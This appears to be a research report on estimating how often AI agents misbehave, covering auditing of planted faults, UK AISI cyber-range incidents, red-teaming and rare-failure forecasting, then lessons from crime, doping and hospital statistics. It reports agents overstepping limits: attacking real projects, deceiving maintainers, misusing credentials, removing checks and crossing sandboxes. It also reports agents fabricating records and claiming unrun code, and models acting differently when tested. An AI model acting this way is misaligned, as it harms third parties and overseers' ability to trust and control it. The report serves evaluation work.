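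Planted faults may also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist the kinds of questions an auditor might ask, whereas a model with a natural fault may have no tendency to hide it. Kane and colleagues' models misbehaved only when told that nobody was checking. By contrast, Google's Gemma 3 has a natural tendency to express apparent distress, which shows up reliably in long conversations.

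Kane and colleagues also tried their limited training on natural faults. Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code it has not run. None of their own test prompts revealed this, and other researchers had found it only through a large automated search for prompts. When Kane and colleagues let training change 5% of the parameters they were adjusting, the model reached 64% of the fabrication level it showed without that limit. The figure was zero for two faults that the earlier search had not found in the model, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs. This is encouraging because it shows that a method tested on planted faults can also pick out a natural one.

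However, researchers can test a method only on natural faults that somebody has already found, and these are probably easier to find than the rest. Tests on planted faults can be selective in a similar way. Kane and colleagues also tested seven AuditBench models, chosen because they clearly showed their faults. That choice was sensible, since no method can find a fault that training failed to plant, but it may also have excluded the subtlest cases.

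Researchers can deliberately make planted faults harder to find. In AuditBench, changing only the training recipe lowered the average success rate from 51.3% to 22.2%, and Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which recipe best resembles future models. An auditor who applies the 58% success rate for text completion to a new model assumes that the new model's faults are about as hard to find as the average fault in these 56 models. If they are more like the faults planted with conversations, the same tool would find fewer than a third of them.

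## Red-teaming by the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI

Red-teamers look for natural faults and have no list of planted ones to check their results against, so a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a serious fault while measuring something else.

### The 122 runs of July 2026

AISI was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that an agent must break into and retrieve protected data from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. They gave the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' *classifiers*, filters that block dangerous activity. Both settings were common in tests of how much a model can do, but the public cannot use the models that way.

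On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff read the agent's log and found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source software project. They stopped all runs within an hour, then searched all 122 with automated scans and expert reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, the earliest from 25 July. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to deceive the project's maintainers into accepting the change. A maintainer rejected the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

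| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The overall rate of 8.2% depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts on a public website that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort, so they are much weaker evidence about frequency than 19 separate incidents would be.

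AISI names several features of the test that made the behaviour more likely. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its scope. However, some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks to attack and named several systems as out of scope, but nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet. A strict count of broken instructions might therefore have missed some of the 19 actions.

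AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Suppose that agents misbehave only under conditions like these, and that one job in 10,000 has those conditions. Agents would then misbehave in about eight of every million jobs, so a company running a million jobs a day would still have about eight cases daily. The figure of one in 10,000 is invented, and the 122 runs don't help to estimate the real one.

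The incident seems unlikely to have been a stunt to show off the developers' models, though the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected this. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service, and much of AISI's account concerns its own mistakes. AISI concedes, for example, that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. A week before the alert, AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

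### GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation

In July, AISI was measuring capability. In its next test, it deliberately looked for the misconduct, which is red-teaming in the usual sense. Transformer reports that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, in an environment similar to those involved in the summer's incidents. This time the internet was also simulated, so the agents could not reach live systems. The classifiers were again off.

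Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its victims through software they trust, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The two percentages would fit 14 and 3 runs out of 48. If AISI ran each model 48 times, the gap between Astra and Sol is too large to attribute to chance, but the gap between Sol and GPT-5.5 is not. By the rule of three, GPT-5.5's true rate could be as high as about 6% even with no attacks in 48 runs.

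The rate depended on the instructions. After AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of these attacks, but agents that work unattended will often get no better answer than the automated one.

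AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. Astra may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, or held back because it suspected a test. It can be hard to stop an agent from working out where it is. In April, AISI reported that, despite countermeasures, an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

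OpenAI's own tests ranked the models the other way round. In realistic browsing and workplace settings, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Both results can be right. Suppose Astra misbehaves in 1% of ordinary jobs and Sol in 3%, while in jobs like AISI's simulation their rates are 29.2% and 6.3%. If *x* is the share of jobs like the simulation, the two models misbehave equally often when

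1% × (1 − *x*) + 29.2% × *x* = 3% × (1 − *x*) + 6.3% × *x*

This gives an *x* of about 8%. Astra misbehaves less often overall than Sol below that share and more often above it. But an attempted supply-chain attack can do far more damage than a careless deletion, so someone who weighs violations by severity might prefer Sol even when the share is well below 8%.

### OpenAI's auditor agents

AISI built its simulation around a failure that earlier models had shown. It warns that a full assessment also requires finding new kinds of failure, and calls this an urgent and open technical question. OpenAI is trying to find new kinds of failure with *auditor agents*, AI agents that search for ways to make another model misbehave.

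OpenAI gives the auditors considerable computing power. An auditor sets up a task, watches how the model responds, and changes the task or its surroundings for the next attempt. OpenAI uses this method to find failures that are too rare to appear in routine use, that need conditions its existing tests do not create, or that would be too damaging to wait for.

The auditors have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that blocked them, and trying to cross a sandbox boundary to recover lost data. They have also found models making up records to replace missing ones without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in its existing tests, OpenAI validates the finding and builds fixed tests from it, which it uses to compare models and try out remedies. The audits also let OpenAI check whether its safeguards would detect and contain such failures.

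These findings don't measure how often a model misbehaves. Suppose an auditor tries 500 versions of a task and the model fabricates records only in the last one. The model's fabrication rate is not 1 in 500, because the auditor chose each version based on the result of the one before and drew none from ordinary work. The fixed test built from the finding does produce a rate, but only for situations like the one the auditor found.

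OpenAI wants these audits to become a core source of evidence in its *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe. A safety case will have to rely partly on audits that found nothing. OpenAI plans to share more results, but it has not yet published how many attempts its auditors made or how many audits found nothing.

### What a fruitless search proves

One confirmed success proves that a model can fail in a certain way, at least under the conditions of the test. No number of failed attempts proves that it cannot. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of triggering the failure, then

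chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a failure has a 0.1% chance of occurring on each attempt, 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding it at least once, so about 37% of such searches would find nothing. Raising the chance of finding it to 95% takes about 3,000 attempts.

The chance that an attempt finds a fault depends on the searcher as well as the model. The table compares three invented searchers looking for the same fault, each starting with a 50% probability that the model has it.

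| Searcher | Chance of success per attempt if the fault exists | Chance of finding it in 1,000 attempts if it exists | Chance that it exists after 1,000 failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.001% | 1% | 49.7% |
| Skilled | 0.1% | 63% | 27% |
| Expert | 1% | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01% |

The novice's 1,000 failures provide almost no evidence, while the expert's are nearly conclusive. In practice, nobody knows the figures in the second column. The attempts may also not be independent. A thousand rewordings of one bad idea may provide little more evidence than a single attempt.

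Red-teamers who stop too early can report an exploitable flaw as harmless. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how experts at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, red-teamed ChatGPT Agent. They found two security flaws and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. After further analysis, they built an attack that worked about half the time.

Evaluators can learn more from a search for violations by reporting how much effort it took. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says that AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. A pass/fail score would have shown no difference between those systems, but the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a general bypass rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes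 to several hours. Such a figure applies only to the attack methods available at the time. Two months later, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces general bypasses for even the best-defended systems.

OpenAI added a related caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, writing that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

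### Forecasting failures that have not yet appeared

A search may find no failures because they are too rare to appear in the number of attempts made. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that the observed rate is then almost always zero. Evaluators cannot use it to distinguish a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. This gives them more information than recording only whether the model misbehaved. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to appear.

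Most prompts have tiny elicitation probabilities, and much of the risk comes from the few with the largest. Jones and colleagues found that the largest probability grows in a regular way as the number of prompts rises. Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the logarithm of that probability by a roughly constant factor, which is one half in the invented example below.

| Number of prompts | Typical elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Source |
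|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | Forecast |

If this developer collected one answer to each of 1,000 prompts, it would probably see no failures. The forecast is that someone who sends 100,000 prompts will find one that elicits a failure about one time in ten. To make real forecasts, the researchers compute −log(−log *p*) for each prompt, where *p* is its elicitation probability. They plot the ten highest values against the logarithm of the number of prompts, fit a straight line, and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that covers events such as record floods, gives reasons to expect a straight line.

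They can then calculate the chance that at least one of many prompts produces the behaviour, by replacing the single *p* in the search formula with a separate one for each prompt:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

This chance can be high even if no single prompt works reliably, because many small probabilities add up.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among up to 90,000. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, 72% were, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.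 Forecasts that are too low give developers false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolates from all the prompts instead of the extremes.

They also tested whether different background instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecast for the worst instruction was off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where nothing in the small sample had made the model choose the bad answer. Jones and colleagues concede that these answers may not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

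The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the sample. Real users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their approach when one fails, so the sample may contain nothing like the prompt that eventually works. Jones and colleagues also never checked their forecasts against real deployment. Williams and colleagues did, using replayed ChatGPT conversations, but only for behaviour common enough to count. Forecasting from extremes could in principle cover much rarer failures, but it requires assuming that the trend continues beyond the data. Every deployment Jones and colleagues simulated was at most 1,000 times as large as the sample, while a popular model may answer billions of requests a day.

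### How much depends on the judge

A judge has to decide whether each attempt succeeded, and a longer search gives the judge more chances to make errors. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 harmless attempts is about 63%. A red team that stops at the first flag could easily report a failure that never happened. If the judge misses half of the real failures, the chance of finding our one-in-a-thousand fault in 1,000 attempts falls from 63% to 39%.

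Results also depend on the definition of success. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues counted an answer as useful to an attacker if it contained a particular keyword, so an answer that used the keyword only in a warning would also have counted.

AISI's staff read transcripts themselves in July, and OpenAI validates its auditors' findings before building tests from them. These checks remove false alarms but do little to catch failures that were missed.

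### Do red-team results exaggerate ordinary risk?

A search that keeps adjusting its prompts can find failures too rare to occur in practice. Jones and colleagues call these false positives, and add that such searches also produce false negatives when they try the wrong prompts. It is therefore a mistake to forecast everyday harm from red-team success rates, as evaluators themselves often warn.

In an AISI test in December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats: the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI can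 reliably break into any hardened organisation. AISI also said the test could understate the danger, partly because a human attacker might steer the model to better results.

For deliberate misuse, though, the worst case is often the right thing to measure, because an attacker, like a red team, looks for a prompt that works and can then use it every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so an attacker could also afford to try again after a failure. The objection is much stronger for accidental misconduct, where nobody is steering the agent towards the bad case and the harm depends on how often ordinary work leads there. The July incident was accidental, so its 8.2% figure needs careful interpretation.

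### Results before and after safeguards

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test models both before and after adding safeguards, and publish both results. At the time, most developers reported only one. Anthropic had published results for versions of Claude that seldom refused requests, and Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place, but OpenAI had tested o1 both ways.

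Bowen and colleagues illustrated the argument with four models. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of questions about hazardous chemistry correctly, so a test of knowledge alone would have rated them about equally dangerous. But GPT-4o complied with 50% of realistic dangerous requests and o1 with under 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with under 15%, but answered only 55% and 45% of the knowledge questions correctly. A test of compliance alone would have rated them the same as o1, although o1 could provide more harmful information if someone got past its refusals. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards and used harmless questions as a stand-in, so the results are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a rating of the models.

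AISI's attack rates for Astra and Sol are results from before safeguards, at least as far as classifiers go. The rate after safeguards is

rate before safeguards × share of attacks that the safeguards miss

If the safeguards missed 5% of Astra's attacks and 25% of Sol's, the rates after safeguards would be about 1.5% for Astra and 1.6% for Sol. Customers would face about the same risk from either model, although AISI's rates alone would make Astra look nearly five times as dangerous. But someone who saw only the rates after safeguards would think the models equally safe, and would badly underestimate the danger if Astra's safeguards failed.

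The first pair matters too, even if the public never gets the model without its safeguards. By December 2025, AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, and people inside a company may work with models that have fewer of them. AISI expects sandboxing and monitoring to become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. The share that the safeguards miss may therefore rise with each new model, so evaluators would have to measure it again each time.

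Bowen and colleagues also want government institutes to have access to models without safeguards, under strict security protocols. AISI had that access in July, but its monitoring was not built to watch the agents in real time. It has since begun to restrict internet access in its cyber ranges and to add monitors that can block an agent during a run. Those controls will make the tests safer but may also give the next model another sign that it is being tested.

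## Undetected offences in crime, sport and hospitals

AI evaluators can rarely say how many violations their monitors and red teams missed. Researchers who study crime, doping and hospital safety have had the same problem with people for decades. They usually address it by comparing the official record with a second measure that doesn't depend on anyone getting caught or confessing.

### Crimes that never reach the police

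Police records include an offence only if the police learn of it and an officer writes it down. A victim survey can also count offences missing from those records, because it asks a random sample of people what has happened to them and whether the police were told. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS, 2025) estimates from its national survey that there were 23.3 violent offences per 1,000 people aged 12 or over in 2024, and that the police were told of 11.2 of these, or 48%.

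The share of offences reported to the police varies a lot by type. BJS's *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* gives 73% for robbery, 69% for aggravated assault, 40% for simple assault and 24% for rape and sexual assault. At these rates, if one town had 100 robberies and another had 300 rapes and sexual assaults, the police would hear of 73 offences in the first and 72 in the second. Comparisons between AI models are distorted in the same way when evaluations detect a larger share of one model's violations than another's.

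The share of offences that police record can also change over time. Ashmore reported in *Police recorded crime rises 13%* that police in England and Wales recorded 5.2 million offences in the year to June 2017, up 13% from 4.6 million the year before, while the victim survey suggested that crime was falling. The Office for National Statistics attributed some of the rise to better recording, although one of its statisticians said the figures did show a rise in incidents. If the number of offences had stayed the same, recording 45% of them instead of 40%, for example, would have produced a 13% rise.

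A count can show change over time only if the method of detection stays the same, and police recording has changed. Police recorded 6.6 million offences in the year to June 2025, up from 4.2 million a decade earlier, and LBC quotes the ONS as saying that improved recording largely explains the increase. The ONS describes the police figures for violent crime as better indicators of police activity than of crime trends.

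Victim surveys also have gaps. Only 49% of the people selected for the US survey in 2024 took part, compared with almost 90% in 1993. Lohr (2025) points out in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* that the published confidence intervals do not cover the resulting bias. If the people who did not answer suffered violence twice as often as those who did, the true rate would be about 35 per 1,000 instead of 23.3. The response rate in England and Wales is similar, at 48%, but ONS says its review found little effect on the reliability of the estimates.

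The ONS prefers police data to the survey for homicide, robbery and offences involving weapons. Murder victims cannot answer a survey, and a random sample will include few victims of any rare crime.

### Asking athletes a randomised question

Doping has no victim who could report it to a survey, so researchers must ask the athletes, who have good reason to lie. The *randomised response technique* gives athletes some protection by mixing chance into their answers. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports on its use at two 2011 events, the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. About 93% of the athletes approached took part, 1,203 at the World Championships and 965 at the Pan-Arab Games.

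Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew, without telling anyone who it was. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether that person was born between January and June. Otherwise, the athlete answered a question about whether they themselves had knowingly used a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months. The tablet recorded only "yes" or "no", so nobody else knew which question the athlete had answered.

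The researchers did know how often each question should come up. About 67.1% of birthdays fall after the 10th of a month, and about half of the remaining athletes should answer "yes" to the harmless question. Therefore

share of "yes" answers = 0.671 × doping rate + 0.329 × 0.5

and solving for the doping rate gives

doping rate = (share of "yes" answers − 0.1645) / 0.671

If 457 of 1,000 athletes say "yes", about 164 of those answers should come from the harmless question. That leaves 293 from the 671 athletes who answered the doping question, or 43.6%, which was the estimate for the World Championships.

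The protection is only partial, because at a doping rate of 43.6%, about four in five "yes" answers come from athletes who doped. A "yes" is therefore grounds for suspicion, but not proof that the athlete doped.

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again. The survey works like a detector with a sensitivity and specificity of about 84% each, because a doper who follows the instructions says "yes" 84% of the time and a clean athlete says "no" equally often. Here, though, the researchers built these errors in on purpose, so they know their size. The errors also make the estimate less precise. The margin of error at the World Championships was about 4.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

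### Two surveys of the same athletes

The estimates were far above the share of positive drug tests, which was 0.5% at the World Championships and 3.6% at the Pan-Arab Games. Some of the gap exists because a drug test detects a substance only for a limited period, while the survey asked about a whole year. An athlete who stopped doping early enough could truthfully answer "yes" and still pass the test.

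Ulrich and colleagues worried that some athletes had tapped "yes" without reading. When they removed at least the fastest 30% of responses, the estimates fell to 30–31% and 45–49%. They argue that most other errors would have made their figures too low, because dopers have a motive to deny doping and clean athletes have little motive to confess to it.

*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022), which shares an author with the 2018 paper, reports much lower figures from a second survey at the same events. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. This format includes a check on whether people follow the instructions. The answers "0" and "5" share a button, and one in 16 athletes who follow the instructions should press it, whether or not they dope. At the World Championships that would be about 75 athletes,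 but 154 pressed it.

Petróczi and colleagues estimated that 32% of athletes at the World Championships had ignored the instructions, assuming that these athletes picked at random among the three lowest answers. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) replied in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* with a different model of the same answers. Their model allows for athletes missing some true statements by accident, because they had to keep the count in their heads.

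| Estimate of doping in the past year | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised question, all answers | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Randomised question, fastest answers removed | 30–31% | 45–49% |
| Count of true statements, Petróczi and colleagues' model | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Count of true statements, Ulrich and colleagues' model | 36.7% | 39.9% |

The two models fit the counts about equally well overall, so the data cannot show which is right. Ulrich and colleagues also calculated that if 55% of athletes doped and everyone counted only three quarters of the true statements, the other model would fit the answers well but estimate a doping rate of 11%.

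A control question about food supplements supports the higher estimates. At the Pan-Arab Games, the randomised question indicated that about 70% of athletes had used supplements in the past year, in line with earlier research. Petróczi and colleagues' model gave 8.6%, which is implausibly low because they also found that about 37% of athletes selected for drug testing had declared taking supplements in the few days before the test.

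But the randomised question may have overestimated doping. Official documents often give 1 January as the birthday of people whose births went unrecorded. Petróczi and colleagues point out that an athlete who thinks of someone with that birthday is sent to the harmless question and has to answer "yes". This would raise a true rate of 21.2% to an estimate of 43.6% only if about 22% of athletes at the World Championships had thought of such a person. The estimate for the Pan-Arab Games would require 41%, which seems too many. Random answers also pull the estimate towards 50%. In a later study of British club athletes, which Petróczi and colleagues summarise, the randomised question gave 55.4% and the count of statements 12.8%. The higher figure would mean that club athletes doped about as much as athletes at the Pan-Arab Games, which would be surprising.

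Ulrich and colleagues note that the 2022 paper analysed answers to a different survey, not the original data. It is sometimes wrongly cited as a reanalysis that corrected the original figures. The true rates at the two events remain unknown, but every estimate in the table is well above the share of positive tests.

A wider review makes the highest figures look unusual. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies and estimated that 14.1% of competitive athletes in samples from several sports had doped in the past year. About 1% of drug tests come back positive. The review shares several authors with the 2022 paper, and its samples include many athletes below elite level, who may dope less. Among the studies that estimated how many respondents did not follow the survey instructions, the average was 28.8%, so protecting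 respondents does not ensure that they comply.

### Reading patients' records

Hospitals traditionally rely on staff reports to count *adverse events*, which are injuries caused by medical care. Researchers can instead search patients' records using the Global Trigger Tool. Reviewers scan a record for *triggers*, which are signs of possible harm such as an abnormal laboratory result or a blood transfusion. If they find one, they read further to decide whether care injured the patient.

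Classen and colleagues compared three ways of detecting adverse events in the United States in 2011. According to *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients*, the trigger method confirmed at least ten times as many as the other methods. The paper also describes a hospital where triggers indicated a rate of harm from drugs of about 28.75%, 37 times the 0.77% indicated by voluntary reports. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* summarises a 2016 review, which concluded that voluntary reports capture about 4% of the events that triggers reveal.

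Record review finds more because it uses records that staff already write to treat the patient. It doesn't depend on anyone recognising a mistake, deciding to report it and filling in a form. Reviewers also look for injuries rather than broken rules, so they can find harm that no rule forbids. In the terms used for AI evaluations, the method avoids losses from low rule coverage and some of those from low sensitivity.

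The 4% figure is still a share of the events found by another imperfect detector. If triggers catch only 80% of adverse events, including everything that staff report, voluntary reports capture 3.2% of the true total. Reviewers can miss harm that set off no trigger or that nobody wrote down. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* warns that one method may miss events that another finds.

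Reviewers also disagree about what counts. In the Estonian study, they agreed in 83–94% of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, averaged 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) examines why published rates vary so widely even though researchers use the same type of tool.

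### Hand-washing with and without an auditor

In these examples, the second measure finds conduct that the official record missed. With hand-washing in hospitals, the problem is that measuring the conduct changes it. Hospitals often send an auditor to watch whether staff clean their hands when they should, and staff do so more often while the auditor is there. Researchers call this the *Hawthorne effect*, and it is the human counterpart of evaluation awareness in models.

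Electronic monitoring can measure the effect of observation on hand hygiene because it continues after the auditor leaves. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites a 2014 finding by Srigley and colleagues that compliance under direct observation was three times as high as an electronic system recorded. It also describes a study in which dispensers logged 21 uses an hour when somebody was watching and 8 when nobody was.

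*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports compliance in two rooms of a Brazilian intensive care unit. While human auditors were present, they recorded compliance on 64.7% of occasions and the electronic system recorded 70.6%. With no auditor present, an improved version of the system recorded 40.3% over 26,421 occasions. By the electronic figures, staff failed to clean their hands on 29.4% of occasions when watched and 59.7% when not. If each failure counts as a violation, the test-to-use ratio is about 0.49.

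The human and electronic measurements roughly agreed when made at the same time, so the auditors were accurately recording what they saw, but their presence had changed it. The comparison is imperfect because the system had changed between the two measurements and the unobserved period covered all 24 hours, including night shifts, when staffing and workload may differ.

Hospitals can limit the effect of observation in several ways, such as using covert auditors, shortening observation periods and giving staff time to get used to being observed. For *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, a study of networked dispensers, the researchers installed the devices several months in advance. But dispensers record only how often staff clean their hands, not how often they should, so the researchers had to assume the needs of a standard patient.

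### Separating violations from detection

Sometimes the only source is a list of detected offences. Buechel and Muehlheusser point out in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* that the same number of detections can come from intensive monitoring of a few offences or light monitoring of many. Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, addressed this ambiguity by modelling violation and detection together. Economists have since applied his approach to US tax audits, allowing for differences in how much evasion examiners detect.

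The basic model has one equation for the chance that somebody breaks a rule and another for the chance that an inspector notices. If inspectors raise no false alarms, the recorded violation rate gives only the product of these two chances. To separate them, researchers need something that affects detection but not violation. Suppose a tax office assigns returns to two inspectors at random, and one records evasion in 12% of returns and the other in 6%. Both inspectors received about the same amount of evasion, so the second detects about half as much of it as the first.

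That still doesn't determine the true rate. It could be 12%, if the inspectors' sensitivities are 100% and 50%, or 24%, if they are 50% and 25%. The record alone shows only that the rate is at least 12%. To estimate the rate itself, researchers must assume either that the best inspector misses nothing or that violations follow a particular mathematical curve. For example, the recorded rate might rise with the temptation to evade tax and level off at 60%. If everybody evades when the temptation is strong enough, the sensitivity must be 60%. But if 20% of people never evade, the same record implies a sensitivity of 75%.

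The model also has to describe correctly how violation and detection are related. The simplest version assumes that, among cases with the same known characteristics, violators are no better at hiding than anyone else would be. This is often doubtful. Heyes (1994) cites extensive anecdotal evidence that firms make their activities harder for environmental inspectors to check. The assumption would also be false for an AI agent that disables its monitor before breaking a rule.

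### What works for AI agents

Random audits carry over well to AI evaluations, because developers can keep complete logs and read any run. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 20 randomly chosen records a month at a Swedish hospital for four years, whether or not staff had reported a problem. The total of 960 records is enough to estimate a rate of 30% to within about three percentage points. Many violations by AI agents are much rarer, and a random sample of this size could easily contain none.

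Developers can therefore reread everything the monitor flags and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a monitor flags 2,000 of 100,000 runs, and reviewers confirm violations in 500 of them. They then read a random 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged runs and find five more violations. This implies that the monitor missed about 490 violations and caught 51% of the total, which is its sensitivity. Because reviewers found only five violations in the sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 160 to 1,140 missed violations, and the sensitivity could be anywhere from 30% to 76%. The developer still learns far more than from the flagged runs alone. Violations that the reviewers overlook would lower the estimated sensitivity further.

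A second source also helps if it records the conduct independently of the first. For an AI agent, the logs of the systems it acts on would be the equivalent of a patient's record. A second AI judge reading the same transcript is a weaker check, because it will miss whatever the transcript leaves out. Victims are also a weak source for computer intrusions because they may not notice them, as happened with Claude's breaches.

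Covert observation can be used in AI evaluations with some changes. The closest equivalents to the Brazilian study are paired runs in which only the signs of monitoring change, and OpenAI's comparison of a test with real use. Paired runs are easier to arrange with an agent than with hospital staff because evaluators can run the agent on the same task repeatedly. Staff might get used to being watched, but evaluators probably can't rely on this with an agent that starts each run with no memory of earlier ones.

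Feinstein's approach could help when human reviewers divide up the transcripts, since a developer can assign transcripts to reviewers at random. There is less need for it with automated monitors, because every monitor can read every run. Evaluators can then compare the monitors' findings directly by capture–recapture, though they must still assume that the monitors do not tend to miss the same violations.

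Anonymous self-report is the one method here that does not carry over to AI models. The randomised question works only if the respondent fears exposure, remembers the conduct, knows something the researcher cannot find out and trusts the procedure. For an athlete, a relative's birthday can decide which question to answer, because the athlete can keep the date private. A developer can usually read an AI model's input and written reasoning, and so learn which question it answered. The model may also have no memory of what it did in earlier runs.

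Randomised response would not protect an AI model as it protects athletes, even if the model's random choice were perfectly private. The method conceals each athlete's answer and reveals the group's rate, and no one can punish an individual athlete on the basis of a group rate. When the respondents are a thousand runs of one AI model, the group rate is that model's violation rate, which a developer would use to decide whether to retrain or withhold the model. A model with a motive to hide its misconduct would therefore have the same motive to lie in the survey.

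## A statistical audit of a safety benchmark

Crime surveys and reviews of patients' records can check an official count because an offence or an injury either happened or didn't. Safety is harder to check if it means a disposition to avoid doing harm, because nobody can observe a disposition directly. Even a complete count of violations would only be indirect evidence of it. Psychologists have the same problem with anxiety and intelligence, and since the 1950s they have developed ways to test whether a score reflects such a property.

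### What makes a score valid

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, use the term *construct* for a quality that no single outside measure fully defines. To find out whether a test measures a construct, researchers use their theory of it to predict what the scores should and should not be related to, and then check. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, students with high scores should seem tense to their friends, and patients with anxiety disorders should score higher than other people, whereas if it measures ambition, the scores should be related to career goals. Cronbach and Meehl call the full set of linked predictions a *nomological network*.

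On this account, the claim "this model is safer because it had fewer recorded violations" needs a theory of safety that predicts something besides the count. For example, it might predict that disabling a model's refusals should worsen its safety score. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports such a check, comparing safe models with models whose refusals had been deliberately disabled. Scores for "concerning" behaviour differed by more than 3.5 points on a 1-to-10 scale. Scores for how realistic the scenario seemed hardly differed between the two groups but varied strongly with model size, so they would be useless as a measure of safety.

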